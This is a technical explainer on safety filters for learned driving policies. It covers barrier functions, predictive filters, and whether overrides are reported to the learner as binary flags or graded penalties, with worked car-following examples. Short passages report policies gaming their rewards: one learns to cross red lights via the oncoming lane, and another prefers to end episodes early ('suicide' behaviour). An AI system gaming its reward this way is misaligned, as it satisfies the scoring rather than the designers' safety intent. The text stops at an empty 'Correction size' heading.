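# Safety filters for learned driving policies: graded penalties and binary unsafe flags as feedback to the learner

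## The learned policy, the filter and the feedback between them

A safety filter sits between a learned driving policy and the car's controls. The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes those that would lead to an unsafe state before the car executes them. Engineers add filters because a learned policy is not guaranteed to act safely in situations outside the experience it learned from.

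During training, a filter that overrides an unsafe action proposed by the policy, replacing it with another, can also send feedback to the learning algorithm. This feedback can be a binary flag, which records only that the proposal was unsafe, or a graded penalty, whose size depends on how unsafe it was. The override protects the car immediately, and the feedback affects what the policy proposes later.

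### One step of driving

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, whereas imitation learning copies recorded human driving. One example is car following, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts among the early and relatively simple uses of reinforcement learning. The policy can observe just the car's speed, its speed relative to the vehicle ahead, and the distance between them. It then outputs an action, here a command to accelerate or brake. The car carries out the command and the traffic moves, which produces a new state. The simulator also returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The learning algorithm stores the state, action, next state and reward as one record, and it uses many such records to improve the policy.

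*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) specifies rewards for policies that drive on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, in steps of 0.1 seconds. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 points, and harsh acceleration subtracts at most 0.01 per step. The penalty for hitting another vehicle grows with speed. At its strictest setting, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points, as much as reaching eight waypoints adds.

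The reward for one step is a poor guide to whether the action was a good one. Hard braking costs a little comfort now and may prevent a crash three seconds later. The algorithm therefore tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of 0.1 seconds. At those values, a collision three seconds ahead keeps about 74% of its weight, and a collision twenty seconds ahead keeps about 13%.

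Since most of the return lies in the future, the algorithm has to estimate it. Many methods do this with a critic, a second learned function that predicts the return from a given state, or from an action in that state. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction with the reward received plus the prediction for the next state. It uses the difference to correct the critic and to measure whether the action turned out better or worse than expected.

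How the policy then changes depends on the algorithm. Some policies choose actions at random from a learned distribution, and for these the update makes better-than-expected actions more likely. Proximal policy optimisation, one of the two methods that dominate recent driving research according to Li and colleagues, works this way. Other policies always give the same action in the same state. For these the algorithm uses the slope of the critic: if slightly harder braking raises the predicted return, the policy shifts towards harder braking. Either way, the policy can only improve where the learning signal separates one action from another, and a filter's feedback can add or fail to add such a separation. (Waymo, the robotaxi company, also has a system called the Critic, but that one evaluates driving in logs and simulations and is unrelated to the critic of a learning algorithm.)

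### Why a collision penalty arrives late

Learning to drive by trial and error involves crashes, and Sisask and colleagues observe that it takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. They trained one policy on 630 years' worth of simulated driving and another on 57, each in eight to ten days of computing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, and it gives a rate of one crash per 24,800 km for the harder streets of San Francisco. A beginner policy would crash constantly, while one good enough for public roads would crash so rarely that it would almost never trigger a collision penalty. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company does its reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the driving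 software collects rewards and penalties without putting anyone at risk.

Simulation removes the physical danger, but if collisions are the only safety event in the reward, a car that clears another by ten centimetres scores the same as one that clears it by two metres. A policy does learn to brake early, because the critic can propagate the penalty for a crash back to the moments before it, but the data must first contain crashes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, that when risk estimates are learned from a binary failure cost, the signal is sparse, learning tends to be slow, and the algorithm learns only by experiencing failures. A continuous measure of the distance to failure lets it learn from near misses too.

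A penalty also applies only to the event that triggers it. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy loses points for crossing it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies on a standard benchmark and attributed about 16% of them to the car having learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane.

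Richer rewards can reduce collisions during training, but they do not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues took policies that collided often and continued their training on simulated maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. With no filter, and with a reward that already penalised a short time to collision, the cars collided on average 2.29 times per kilometre. A more careful reward, which penalised an action as soon as braking to a standstill could no longer keep the vehicles safe, reduced this to 0.96. With a filter that overrode the policy to enforce the same braking condition, there were no collisions in any of the 20 training runs.

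### Judging, replacing and reporting

Hsu and colleagues define a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a running system and modifies its intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Under this definition, a filter must judge actions and be able to replace them, but it need not report its judgements to the learner.

The filter judges whether a proposed action is acceptable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines this judgement as a function that returns 1 if it can verify the action as safe in the current state and 0 otherwise. The filter must check that the car can still stay safe after the action, because a car that hasn't hit anything may already be travelling too fast to stop in time. The safe set is the set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, under the filter's assumptions.

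The verification that Krasowski and colleagues describe may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as its model covers how the real system behaves. This is ordinary caution when the filter overrides actions, but it has a less obvious drawback when rejections also serve as feedback, because a learner penalized for every rejection will sometimes be penalized for good driving.

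When the filter rejects an action, it may replace it with a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, or with the acceptable action closest to the one proposed. Barrier functions and predictive filters are two common ways to determine which actions are acceptable. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a broadly similar component in the company's commercial robotaxis, a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

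Reporting concerns the training record. When a filter replaces the policy's proposed action with another, the designer has to decide what to put in that record. The simplest arrangement, which Krasowski and colleagues call "naive", pairs the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, and does not mark the intervention. A second arrangement keeps the same record but reports the intervention by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

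A filter can therefore judge and replace actions without passing its judgments to the policy. This happens when engineers attach the filter only after training. The car is then safer, but the policy is unchanged and, as Xu and colleagues note, keeps proposing unsafe actions. It also happens when the filter runs during training but the reward contains no safety term. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose this design for *FAITH*, a method for robots, on the grounds that safety penalties and task rewards can push a policy in opposite directions. Their policy still learns something about the filter from the consequences of the filtered actions, because its return falls when a proposal leads to an intervention that slows its progress. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return it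 earned without a filter.

That result depends on the filter staying on. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with a filter but no safety reward performed well with the filter active and degraded markedly without it, a problem known as filter dependence. Problems can also occur while the filter is running. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a study using small drones, describes "chattering", in which a controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them, making the motion oscillating and inefficient. Passengers in a car would feel this as a jerky ride.

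### A flag and a penalty for the same mistake

Suppose a car travelling at 26 m/s (about 94 km/h) comes up behind a lorry holding a steady 20 m/s, and the gap is down to 14 metres. The filter requires the car to brake hard enough that, if it held that braking, the gap would never fall below 5 metres. Braking at 2 m/s² just satisfies this rule, since the car loses its extra 6 m/s in three seconds and closes 9 metres in that time. If the policy proposes weaker braking, the filter substitutes 2 m/s². The table compares the feedback for three proposals, using a constant penalty of 1 for the flag and a graded penalty equal to the correction size, which is the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

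| Proposed action | Executed action | Binary flag | Constant penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² | safe | 0 | 0 |
| Brake at 1.5 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² | unsafe | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² | unsafe | 1 | 4 |

With no report, the learner cannot tell the second and third proposals apart. As Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, the car does the same thing after both and so earns the same reward, however close the original proposal was to being safe. The binary flag separates the two unsafe proposals from the safe one but gives both the same penalty. The graded penalty is eight times larger for accelerating than for braking a little too gently, and it shrinks steadily as the proposal moves towards the acceptable range. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues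 object to the constant penalty because it does not depend on how unsafe the action was.

The graded penalty and the binary flag both improve on the collision penalty by reaching the learner earlier, while the lorry is still 14 metres away. The graded penalty also indicates severity, and any case for preferring it to the flag has to rest on that extra information.

Correction size is an imperfect measure of severity. It is the distance between the proposed action and its replacement, which is only loosely related to the harm that the filter prevented. It is also zero for every accepted proposal, whatever the proposal's safety margin. *RefineDrive* (2026), which trains models that output whole trajectories, criticizes binary verdicts for hiding both how severe a failure is and how much margin a safe trajectory has. Its continuous safety score grades safe trajectories as well as unsafe ones.

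### What depends on the form of the feedback

A graded penalty carries more information than a binary unsafe flag, but it is unclear whether this changes what the policy learns. A learner that tries many different actions might recover much of the same information from which proposals pass the filter. Xu and colleagues used a graded penalty whenever they trained with a filter and did not test a constant one, so their results cannot show whether the grading makes a difference.

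The same doubt applies to adaptation. In their experiments, policies trained with every type of reward collided when they drove without a filter on the map they had not trained on. A policy that moves to new roads, different traffic or another vehicle will probably have to keep learning there, and the form of the feedback might affect how quickly it stops proposing unsafe actions.

When a policy trains on real vehicles, the override provides the main protection, and the form of the feedback helps only indirectly. Xu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the override that holds if the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and share their positions and routes without delay. These assumptions hold only approximately on a real road, and all of their tests were in simulation. Feedback that leads to fewer unsafe proposals would make the car rely on these assumptions less often, but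 this benefit is smaller than the protection the override provides.

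## How the override judges and replaces an action

Every safety filter relies in some way on a fallback, which Hsu and colleagues describe as a manoeuvre or control policy that can keep the car safe, starting from its present state. At each step, the filter only has to make sure that the fallback would still work after the next action, even if the car never uses it. If the fallback works at the start and the filter blocks every action that would rule it out, the fallback works at every later step too. Filters differ in how they check this and in what they substitute for a rejected action.

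### A safe distance and a backup manoeuvre

The simplest filters compare the gap to the vehicle ahead with a minimum, and brake when the gap is too short. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 22.5 metres behind a leader travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). At constant speeds, the car would hit the leader in 4.5 seconds. If the leader brakes, there is less time. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, describes a filter for highway driving with a safe distance that allows for this:

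$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l} + \delta v$$

Here $v$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the car and the leader, $a$ and $a_l$ are their maximum braking decelerations, and $\delta$ is the car's reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the leader's, and the third is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. The formula comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a formal model that defines safe driving with logical rules and formulas.

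If both vehicles can brake at 5 m/s² and the reaction time is zero, the car needs 40 metres to stop and the leader needs 22.5. The safe distance is the difference, 17.5 metres, so the car has 5 metres to spare.

Wang assumes that both cars can brake equally hard and that the follower reacts instantly. A reaction time of half a second would add 10 metres to the safe distance. A leader able to brake at 8 m/s² would raise it to 25.9 metres. Either change would make the 22.5-metre gap unsafe.

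Once the gap fails the test, the filter needs a replacement action. Zhang, Kacem and colleagues use the simplest one, braking, in *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*. Their policy chooses between driving at 5 m/s, creeping at 1 m/s and braking to a standstill. An RSS library checks whether the situation is dangerous. If it is, and the policy has chosen anything other than braking, the checker brakes and raises a binary flag. It raises no flag if the policy has already chosen to brake, so the flag records only wrong responses to danger.

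*Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes two filters developed at Ford and tested in simulation. One is rule-based. Once a second, the policy picks a speed command (accelerate, maintain, brake or brake hard) and a lane command (stay, move left or move right). If the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and the gap is too small for the closing speed, the filter chooses a new speed command based on the time to collision. It brakes hard, at 4 m/s², if that time is below one threshold, and at 2 m/s² if it is below a second, longer threshold. Otherwise it holds the current speed. It also blocks or aborts a lane change if the gaps to the surrounding vehicles fail the same test. In the example above, the car could therefore brake only at 0, 2 or 4 m/s², depending on the thresholds the engineers had set.

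Braking can be a poor backup, because a car that stops in a junction may block crossing traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff give their filter two fail-safe manoeuvres: brake to a standstill, or accelerate out of the junction and then brake. The policy has 63 regular actions, each combining a lane, a direction and an acceleration. For each meaningful action, the filter plans a trajectory that ends with a fail-safe manoeuvre. It then checks that the whole trajectory keeps a safe distance and stays out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could have reached by then. The policy can choose only from the actions that pass. If none pass, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to its previous action, which the filter has already checked.

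This design removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the filter has no unsafe proposals to correct. It suits a short list of actions. Wang notes that when steering and acceleration can take any value, working out the whole safe region and building it into the policy can be intractable. Wang's filter therefore corrects unsafe proposals after the policy makes them.

### A barrier function and the nearest safe action

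A simple test on the gap does nothing until the car reaches the limit, where only full braking will do. A barrier function makes the car start braking earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For car following, Wang uses the spare distance, which in the example is 5 metres:

$$h = \text{gap} - \frac{v^2 - v_l^2}{2a} = 22.5 - \frac{20^2 - 15^2}{2 \times 5} = 5 \text{ m}$$

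The barrier condition limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant $\gamma$ is positive, and Wang's default inside the safe set is 3 per second. When $h$ is 5 metres, it may fall at up to 15 metres per second, when it is 1 metre it may fall at up to 3 metres per second, and at zero it must not fall at all. Even if $h$ always fell as fast as the condition allows, it would shrink exponentially towards zero and never cross it.

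The filter has to turn this condition into a limit on the car's acceleration $u$. Differentiating $h$ gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (v_l - v) - \frac{v\,u - v_l\,u_l}{a}$$

where $u_l$ is the leader's acceleration. The filter doesn't know what the leader is about to do, so Wang assumes the worst. In the example, that means the leader brakes fully, at $u_l = -5$ m/s². The derivative becomes $-20 - 4u$, and the barrier condition becomes

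$$-20 - 4u \ge -15 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u \le -1.25 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The car must therefore brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder, even though it still has 5 metres to spare. If the filter instead assumes that the leader will hold its speed, $u_l$ is zero, the derivative is $-5 - 4u$, and the limit becomes $u \le 2.5$ m/s², which allows the car to accelerate. The table gives the highest acceleration allowed at other gaps, with the speeds unchanged.

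| Gap (m) | $h$ (m) | Limit if the leader brakes fully (m/s²) | Limit if the leader holds its speed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |
| 20 | 2.5 | −3.125 | 0.625 |
| 22.5 | 5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 0.625 | 4.375 |
| 27.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

Under the full-braking assumption, the limit reaches −5 m/s², the hardest the car can brake, exactly when $h$ reaches zero. This barrier therefore never requires more braking than the car can deliver while it is inside the safe set. The constant $\gamma$ determines how early braking begins. At a gap of 22.5 metres, $\gamma = 1$ would require braking at 3.75 m/s², while $\gamma = 4$ would let the car hold its speed.

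The filter then looks for the acceptable action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in the action. A computer can solve a small one at every control step. When acceleration is the only action, the filter leaves a proposal to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged but replaces a proposal to hold speed with braking at 1.25 m/s², so the correction size is 1.25.

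A car on a highway has to satisfy many such constraints at once. Wang's filter has barriers for the vehicles ahead and behind, vehicles merging illegally, the lane or road edges and the speed limit. It also approximates tyre grip with 16 linear constraints. Each constraint rules out some combinations of steering and acceleration, and the filter picks the remaining combination closest to the policy's proposed action.

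The second Ford filter also uses barrier functions and quadratic programmes, but it requires a gap of 6 metres plus the distance the car covers in one second, whatever the leader's speed. For the example car, this comes to 26 metres. A situation with 5 metres to spare under Wang's barrier is therefore 3.5 metres outside the safe set under Ford's. If the penalty were computed from $h$, the same proposal could receive no penalty with one filter and a large one with the other.

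Ford's filter must also choose between braking and steering. The distance needed to brake behind an obstacle grows with the square of the closing speed, while the distance needed to steer around it grows only in proportion to that speed. The filter therefore favours braking at low closing speeds and steering at high ones. To steer, it solves one quadratic programme for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, and generally uses the solution with the lower objective value. If neither programme has a solution, even after the filter has swapped its steering constraints for braking ones, the car brakes as hard as it can.

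### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Hsu and colleagues say that finding a barrier function, which must be done before a filter can use it, is often difficult. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by planning ahead while the car drives. In its simplest form, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback, such as braking to a standstill. It accepts the action if the simulated car ends up safe.

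A more flexible version searches for a safe continuation. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 centimetres wide. Eighty times a second, it solves this problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathcal{U},\;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f$$

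The filter starts from the car's current state $x_0$ and looks for a sequence of $N = 60$ steering and drive commands, covering three quarters of a second. The function $f$ models the car's motion, including tyre slip. Every predicted state must keep the car on the track ($\mathcal{X}$), every command must be within the car's physical limits ($\mathcal{U}$), and the last state must lie in a terminal safe set ($\mathcal{S}_f$). Among the plans that meet these constraints, the filter chooses the one whose first command is closest to the proposed command. If the proposed command can itself begin a safe plan, the correction is zero. The car executes the first command of the chosen plan, and the filter discards the rest and plans again.

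Without the terminal set, a plan could end with the car still on the track but about to hit the wall. The set contains states close to the centre line and to a steady speed, from which a simple controller can keep the car on the track. It also ensures that the filter will find a plan at the next step, because the filter can take the previous plan, drop the command the car has just executed, and add one command from the simple controller at the end.

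This argument is fully valid only if the model is exact. Tearle and colleagues' proof also does not cover the whole track, because their terminal set is valid only for stretches of constant curvature. They relied on the controller to handle the transitions between these stretches. In the experiments, the filter kept the car on the track while a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners. It also protected the car while a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller, intervening repeatedly in the first round of training and hardly at all a few rounds later.

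A predictive filter can allow an action that a barrier filter would change. Suppose the car in the earlier example proposes to hold its speed for a tenth of a second, and the leader brakes fully. The spare distance falls from 5 metres to 3. The car could still stop in time by braking fully from there, so a predictive filter that checks only for a safe continuation accepts the proposal. The barrier filter would already be braking at 1.25 m/s², because it limits how quickly the car may use up its spare distance.

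### Switching to a backup or making a small correction

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) directly compared late and early intervention, using human drivers instead of a learned policy. In the study, 83 people raced around the Silverstone circuit in a simulator. Some drove with a "last-resort" filter, some with a "human-centred" filter that made small corrections, and some with no filter.

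Both filters used the same neural network to judge safety. For any state and action, the network estimated how close the car would come to the track edge or an opponent if it drove as safely as possible from then on. The last-resort filter left the driver alone until this estimated distance reached zero, then took over and ignored the driver's input. The human-centred filter applied a version of the barrier condition that required each action to preserve at least a fixed fraction of the estimated distance. When the driver's input failed that test, the filter replaced it with the closest input that passed.

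The human-centred filter corrected drivers early and gently. It intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the other filter, but changed the drivers' inputs by an average of only 0.184, compared with 0.305, on a scale from −1 to 1 for each of steering, throttle and brake. The benefit was mainly a better ride, which was less jerky and in which drivers reported feeling more in control. The human-centred filter significantly reduced failures compared with no filter, but the difference in safety between the two filters was not statistically significant.

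The figures still matter for feedback to a learned policy, even though it has no sense of control to lose. The human-centred filter intervened more often but made smaller corrections on average, so a binary flag would have recorded more unsafe driving with that filter, while the average correction size would have indicated less.

Nageshrao and colleagues give an example in which a backup from a fixed list was not enough. The car and another vehicle are travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) when the policy begins a lane change. Two seconds later the other vehicle brakes at 0.35 g, about 3.4 m/s², for three seconds. The rule-based filter reacts too late and the car crashes, while the barrier filter avoids the collision. The rules replace a speed command only when the car is already faster than the vehicle ahead, which may be why they reacted late. The barrier filter also had the advantages of adjusting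 the steering continuously and updating its commands ten times a second. This is a single scenario chosen by the filters' developers, so it shows that a coarse rule can fail but not how often.

### Where overrides fail

Another driver can push the car out of the safe set through no fault of the policy. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s when a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. The safe distance is 17.5 metres, so $h$ drops to −7.5. Outside the safe set, Wang's filter first tries to restore safety within a single time step, which is 0.04 seconds in the highway data. This would require braking at about 52 m/s², ten times the car's maximum, so the quadratic programme has no solution.

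Wang's filter then relaxes the problem. It drops the requirement to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind and requires only that the car avoid hitting it. It also optimises $\gamma$ to find the fastest recovery the car can achieve while keeping the correction small. In the example, the car brakes fully. It regains its safe distance in half a second if the vehicle that cut in holds its speed, but if that vehicle also brakes fully, the shortfall remains and the two may collide. Wang calls the filter's guarantee "legal safety", meaning that it holds as long as other drivers obey the traffic rules.

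Other filters deal with the same problem by softening some constraints. Ford's filter can let the car leave the road briefly if that is the only way to avoid a collision. Tearle and colleagues soften the track limits and the terminal set so that the optimiser always returns a solution. Softening constraints keeps the filter running, but the solution may no longer be safe.

Any filter that switches to a backup at the edge of the safe set can cause chattering, the back-and-forth between policy and filter that makes a ride jerky, even with no other vehicle nearby. Tearle and colleagues reduce it by adding a small penalty for rapid changes in the commands. Similarly, once Ford's filter has chosen a side for passing an obstacle, it changes to the other only if that side's penalty would be less than half as large.

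Smooth barrier filters can chatter too. The theory assumes that the filter updates continuously, but a computer updates it in steps and holds each command until the next one. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…* that this is a problem in states where the action has almost no immediate effect on $h$. The barrier condition then barely restricts the action, so the filter accepts nearly any action for a whole step and may have to correct sharply at the next. In one of their simulations, the controller's command was constant at −0.1, but the filtered command swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set even though the filter updated every millisecond.

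They saw the same behaviour on a small drone. The drone stopped leaving the safe set, and chattered far less, when they biased the filter towards a known safe command in the problem states. They did not test cars, but Wang's car-following barrier has a problem state too. The effect of acceleration on $dh/dt$ is proportional to the car's speed, so it is zero at a standstill. A car stopped half a metre behind a stationary lorry would satisfy the barrier condition for one step however hard it accelerated.

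Cautious assumptions can cause the opposite problem by restricting the car so much that it cannot drive normally. A filter that prepares for the worst that every other road user could do may never allow a merge. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the exit after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Some filters therefore use traffic rules or observations of the other drivers to narrow the range of behaviour they prepare for.

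In the car-following example, suppose the filter assumes that the leader will never brake harder than 2 m/s². At a gap of 22.5 metres, the car may now accelerate at up to 1 m/s² instead of having to brake. But at a gap of 17.5 metres, the filter requires braking at only 2.75 m/s², so if the leader then brakes at 5 m/s², the car leaves the safe set.

The assumption also affects the feedback. At 22.5 metres, a policy that proposes holding its speed receives a correction of 1.25 m/s² under the full-braking assumption and none under the gentle-braking assumption.

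All of these calculations depend on the car's sensor measurements. If the car in the example overestimates the gap by 5 metres, the filter allows it to accelerate at 2.5 m/s² when it should be braking at 1.25 m/s². An error in the leader's speed can have a larger effect, because the formula squares that speed. If the car measures 17 m/s instead of 15 m/s, the filter calculates that there are 11.4 metres to spare and allows an acceleration of 3.55 m/s².

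Hsu and colleagues note that most filters assume the car perceives its surroundings accurately, and that those designed for imperfect perception have to guard against everything the sensors might have missed. One such filter, for a robot moving among stationary obstacles, accepts an action only if the robot could still stop within the space it has already observed to be free. On a road, the filter would also have to allow for vehicles that could emerge from behind a parked van, which again makes it too cautious. A perception error also corrupts the feedback, because a filter that wrongly detects a safe gap leaves the unsafe proposed action unchanged and reports a correction of zero.

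## The signals a filter can return to the learner

After the filter overrides an action, the designer has to choose whether the training record contains the proposed action or the executed one, and whether to change the reward and by how much.

### What to store after an override

The car from the previous section is travelling at 20 m/s, 22.5 metres behind a leader travelling at 15 m/s. Its barrier filter, which assumes that the leader may brake fully, requires braking at 1.25 m/s² or harder. The policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², but the filter makes the car brake at 1.25 m/s² instead, and the car earns a reward $r$ for the step. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this step. In the table, $p$ is a penalty.

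| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | $r$ |
| Adaption penalty | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | $r - p$ |
| Safe action | Brake at 1.25 m/s² | $r$ |
| Both (two entries) | Accelerate at 2 m/s²; brake at 1.25 m/s² | $r - p$; $r$ |

The next state is always the one the car actually reached. If the filter accepts a proposal, there is no penalty, and the proposed and executed actions are the same, so it doesn't matter which one is recorded.

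The best record depends on whether the learning algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns only from actions that its current policy chose. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, can also learn from the actions of older versions of the policy or of a different controller.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action. The update changes the probability of each stored action on the assumption that the current policy chose it. Suppose the policy in the example draws its accelerations from a bell curve centred on 2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Braking at 1.25 m/s² is 6.5 standard deviations away, so the policy would almost never choose it, and an update based on that action would be badly distorted. Storing the proposed action avoids this problem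 by treating the filter as part of the environment, so "accelerate at 2 m/s²" is a command that makes the car brake gently in this state.

Off-policy algorithms can store either the action the policy proposed or the action the vehicle executed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe storing the executed action as treating the filter as an expert. The record is then physically accurate because, when the filter brakes, it pairs the braking with the motion it produced.

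The drawback of training the critic on executed actions is that it learns only about actions that passed the filter, while the policy update still relies on its values for unsafe proposals. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no data supports those values. Storing executed actions also meant running the filter on every action used to compute the critic's training targets, which made their training about six times slower. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a penalty on corrections, one run in ten failed to learn when the critic used executed actions, and none failed when it used proposed actions. This difference is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with their point about the missing data.

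Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five algorithms with ten training runs each. The penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or with the nearest safe one. Storing the executed action helped with the nearest-action filter but made training worse with random replacements, most noticeably for PPO. A random replacement usually changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the stored action.

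Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty record where possible, and using the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They found that a constant penalty was enough to improve training. Their comparison supports reporting interventions to the learner, but it doesn't show that the report has to be graded.

Storing the corrected action can also make the policy more dependent on the filter. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested this on a pendulum ("run time assurance" is another name for a safety filter). In one set of runs, policies trained on the corrected action scored 851 with the filter on and 307 with it off, while policies trained in the other ways scored about 988 either way. The problem did not appear in another set of pendulum runs, where the corrected-action policies did as well as the others.

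A designer can also record different data for different components. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a control policy, a safety filter and a model of the system's motion. The policy's data contain the proposed action and a penalised reward. The motion model's data contain the executed action and no penalty, because the model has to predict the effect of the commands the system carried out.

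### Flags, constant penalties and ending the episode

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a general formula for penalising an override:

$$r' = r - \alpha P(u_{\text{proposed}}, u_{\text{executed}})$$

The function $P$ measures the override, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much this measure counts relative to the rest of the reward. The next table compares several choices of $P$ for three proposals in the car-following example. The car executes the first proposal unchanged and brakes at 1.25 m/s² for the other two.

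| Signal | Formula | Brake at 2 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary flag | 1 if the filter rejects the proposal, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correction size (m/s²) | $\lvert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rvert$ | 0 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared correction | $(u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}})^2$ | 0 | 0.0625 | 10.56 |
| Barrier residual (m/s) | $dh/dt + \gamma h$ | +3 | −1 | −13 |
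| Time to collision (s) | gap ÷ closing speed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first three are penalties, which grow as the proposal gets worse. The residual and the time to collision shrink as the proposal gets worse, so a designer has to convert them into penalties before using them.

Every filter can supply the flag, because every filter decides whether to accept each action. This includes rule-based filters that replace an unsafe command with braking and never calculate how far the command was from being acceptable. Multiplying the flag by a fixed weight gives the constant penalty. Some designs instead replace the whole reward with a fixed negative number, which also removes any credit for progress during that step.

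Another option is to end the training episode when the policy makes a mistake, so the learner loses all the reward it would have collected later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), which includes experiments with a simulated car, notes that this implicitly encourages safe behaviour. If a car earns 0.1 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future reward is 10 points, so ending the episode lowers its return by about as much as a penalty of 10.

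The effect reverses if the expected future reward is negative. A car that loses 0.1 points per step, perhaps through penalties for delay and jerky driving, avoids losing another 10 points when the episode ends. The learner then has an incentive to make the mistake. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the learner is the filter itself, calls this "suicide" behaviour and adds rewards to prevent it.

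Eisele and colleagues also train their filter by reinforcement learning, and they avoid the problem by combining termination with a large penalty. The filter receives 1 point for each safe step. A failure ends the episode and subtracts $1/(1-\gamma)$ points, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 100 points, equal to the discounted total for staying safe forever. Failing immediately is therefore the worst possible outcome.

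Termination is still a binary signal. If the designer ends the episode whenever the filter rejects a proposal, it ends whether the policy proposed braking slightly too gently or accelerating towards the car ahead. The learner loses whatever reward lay ahead, and that amount has little to do with how unsafe the proposal was. Termination also gives up one of the benefits of an override, which keeps the car safe so that it can continue collecting data.

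### Correction size

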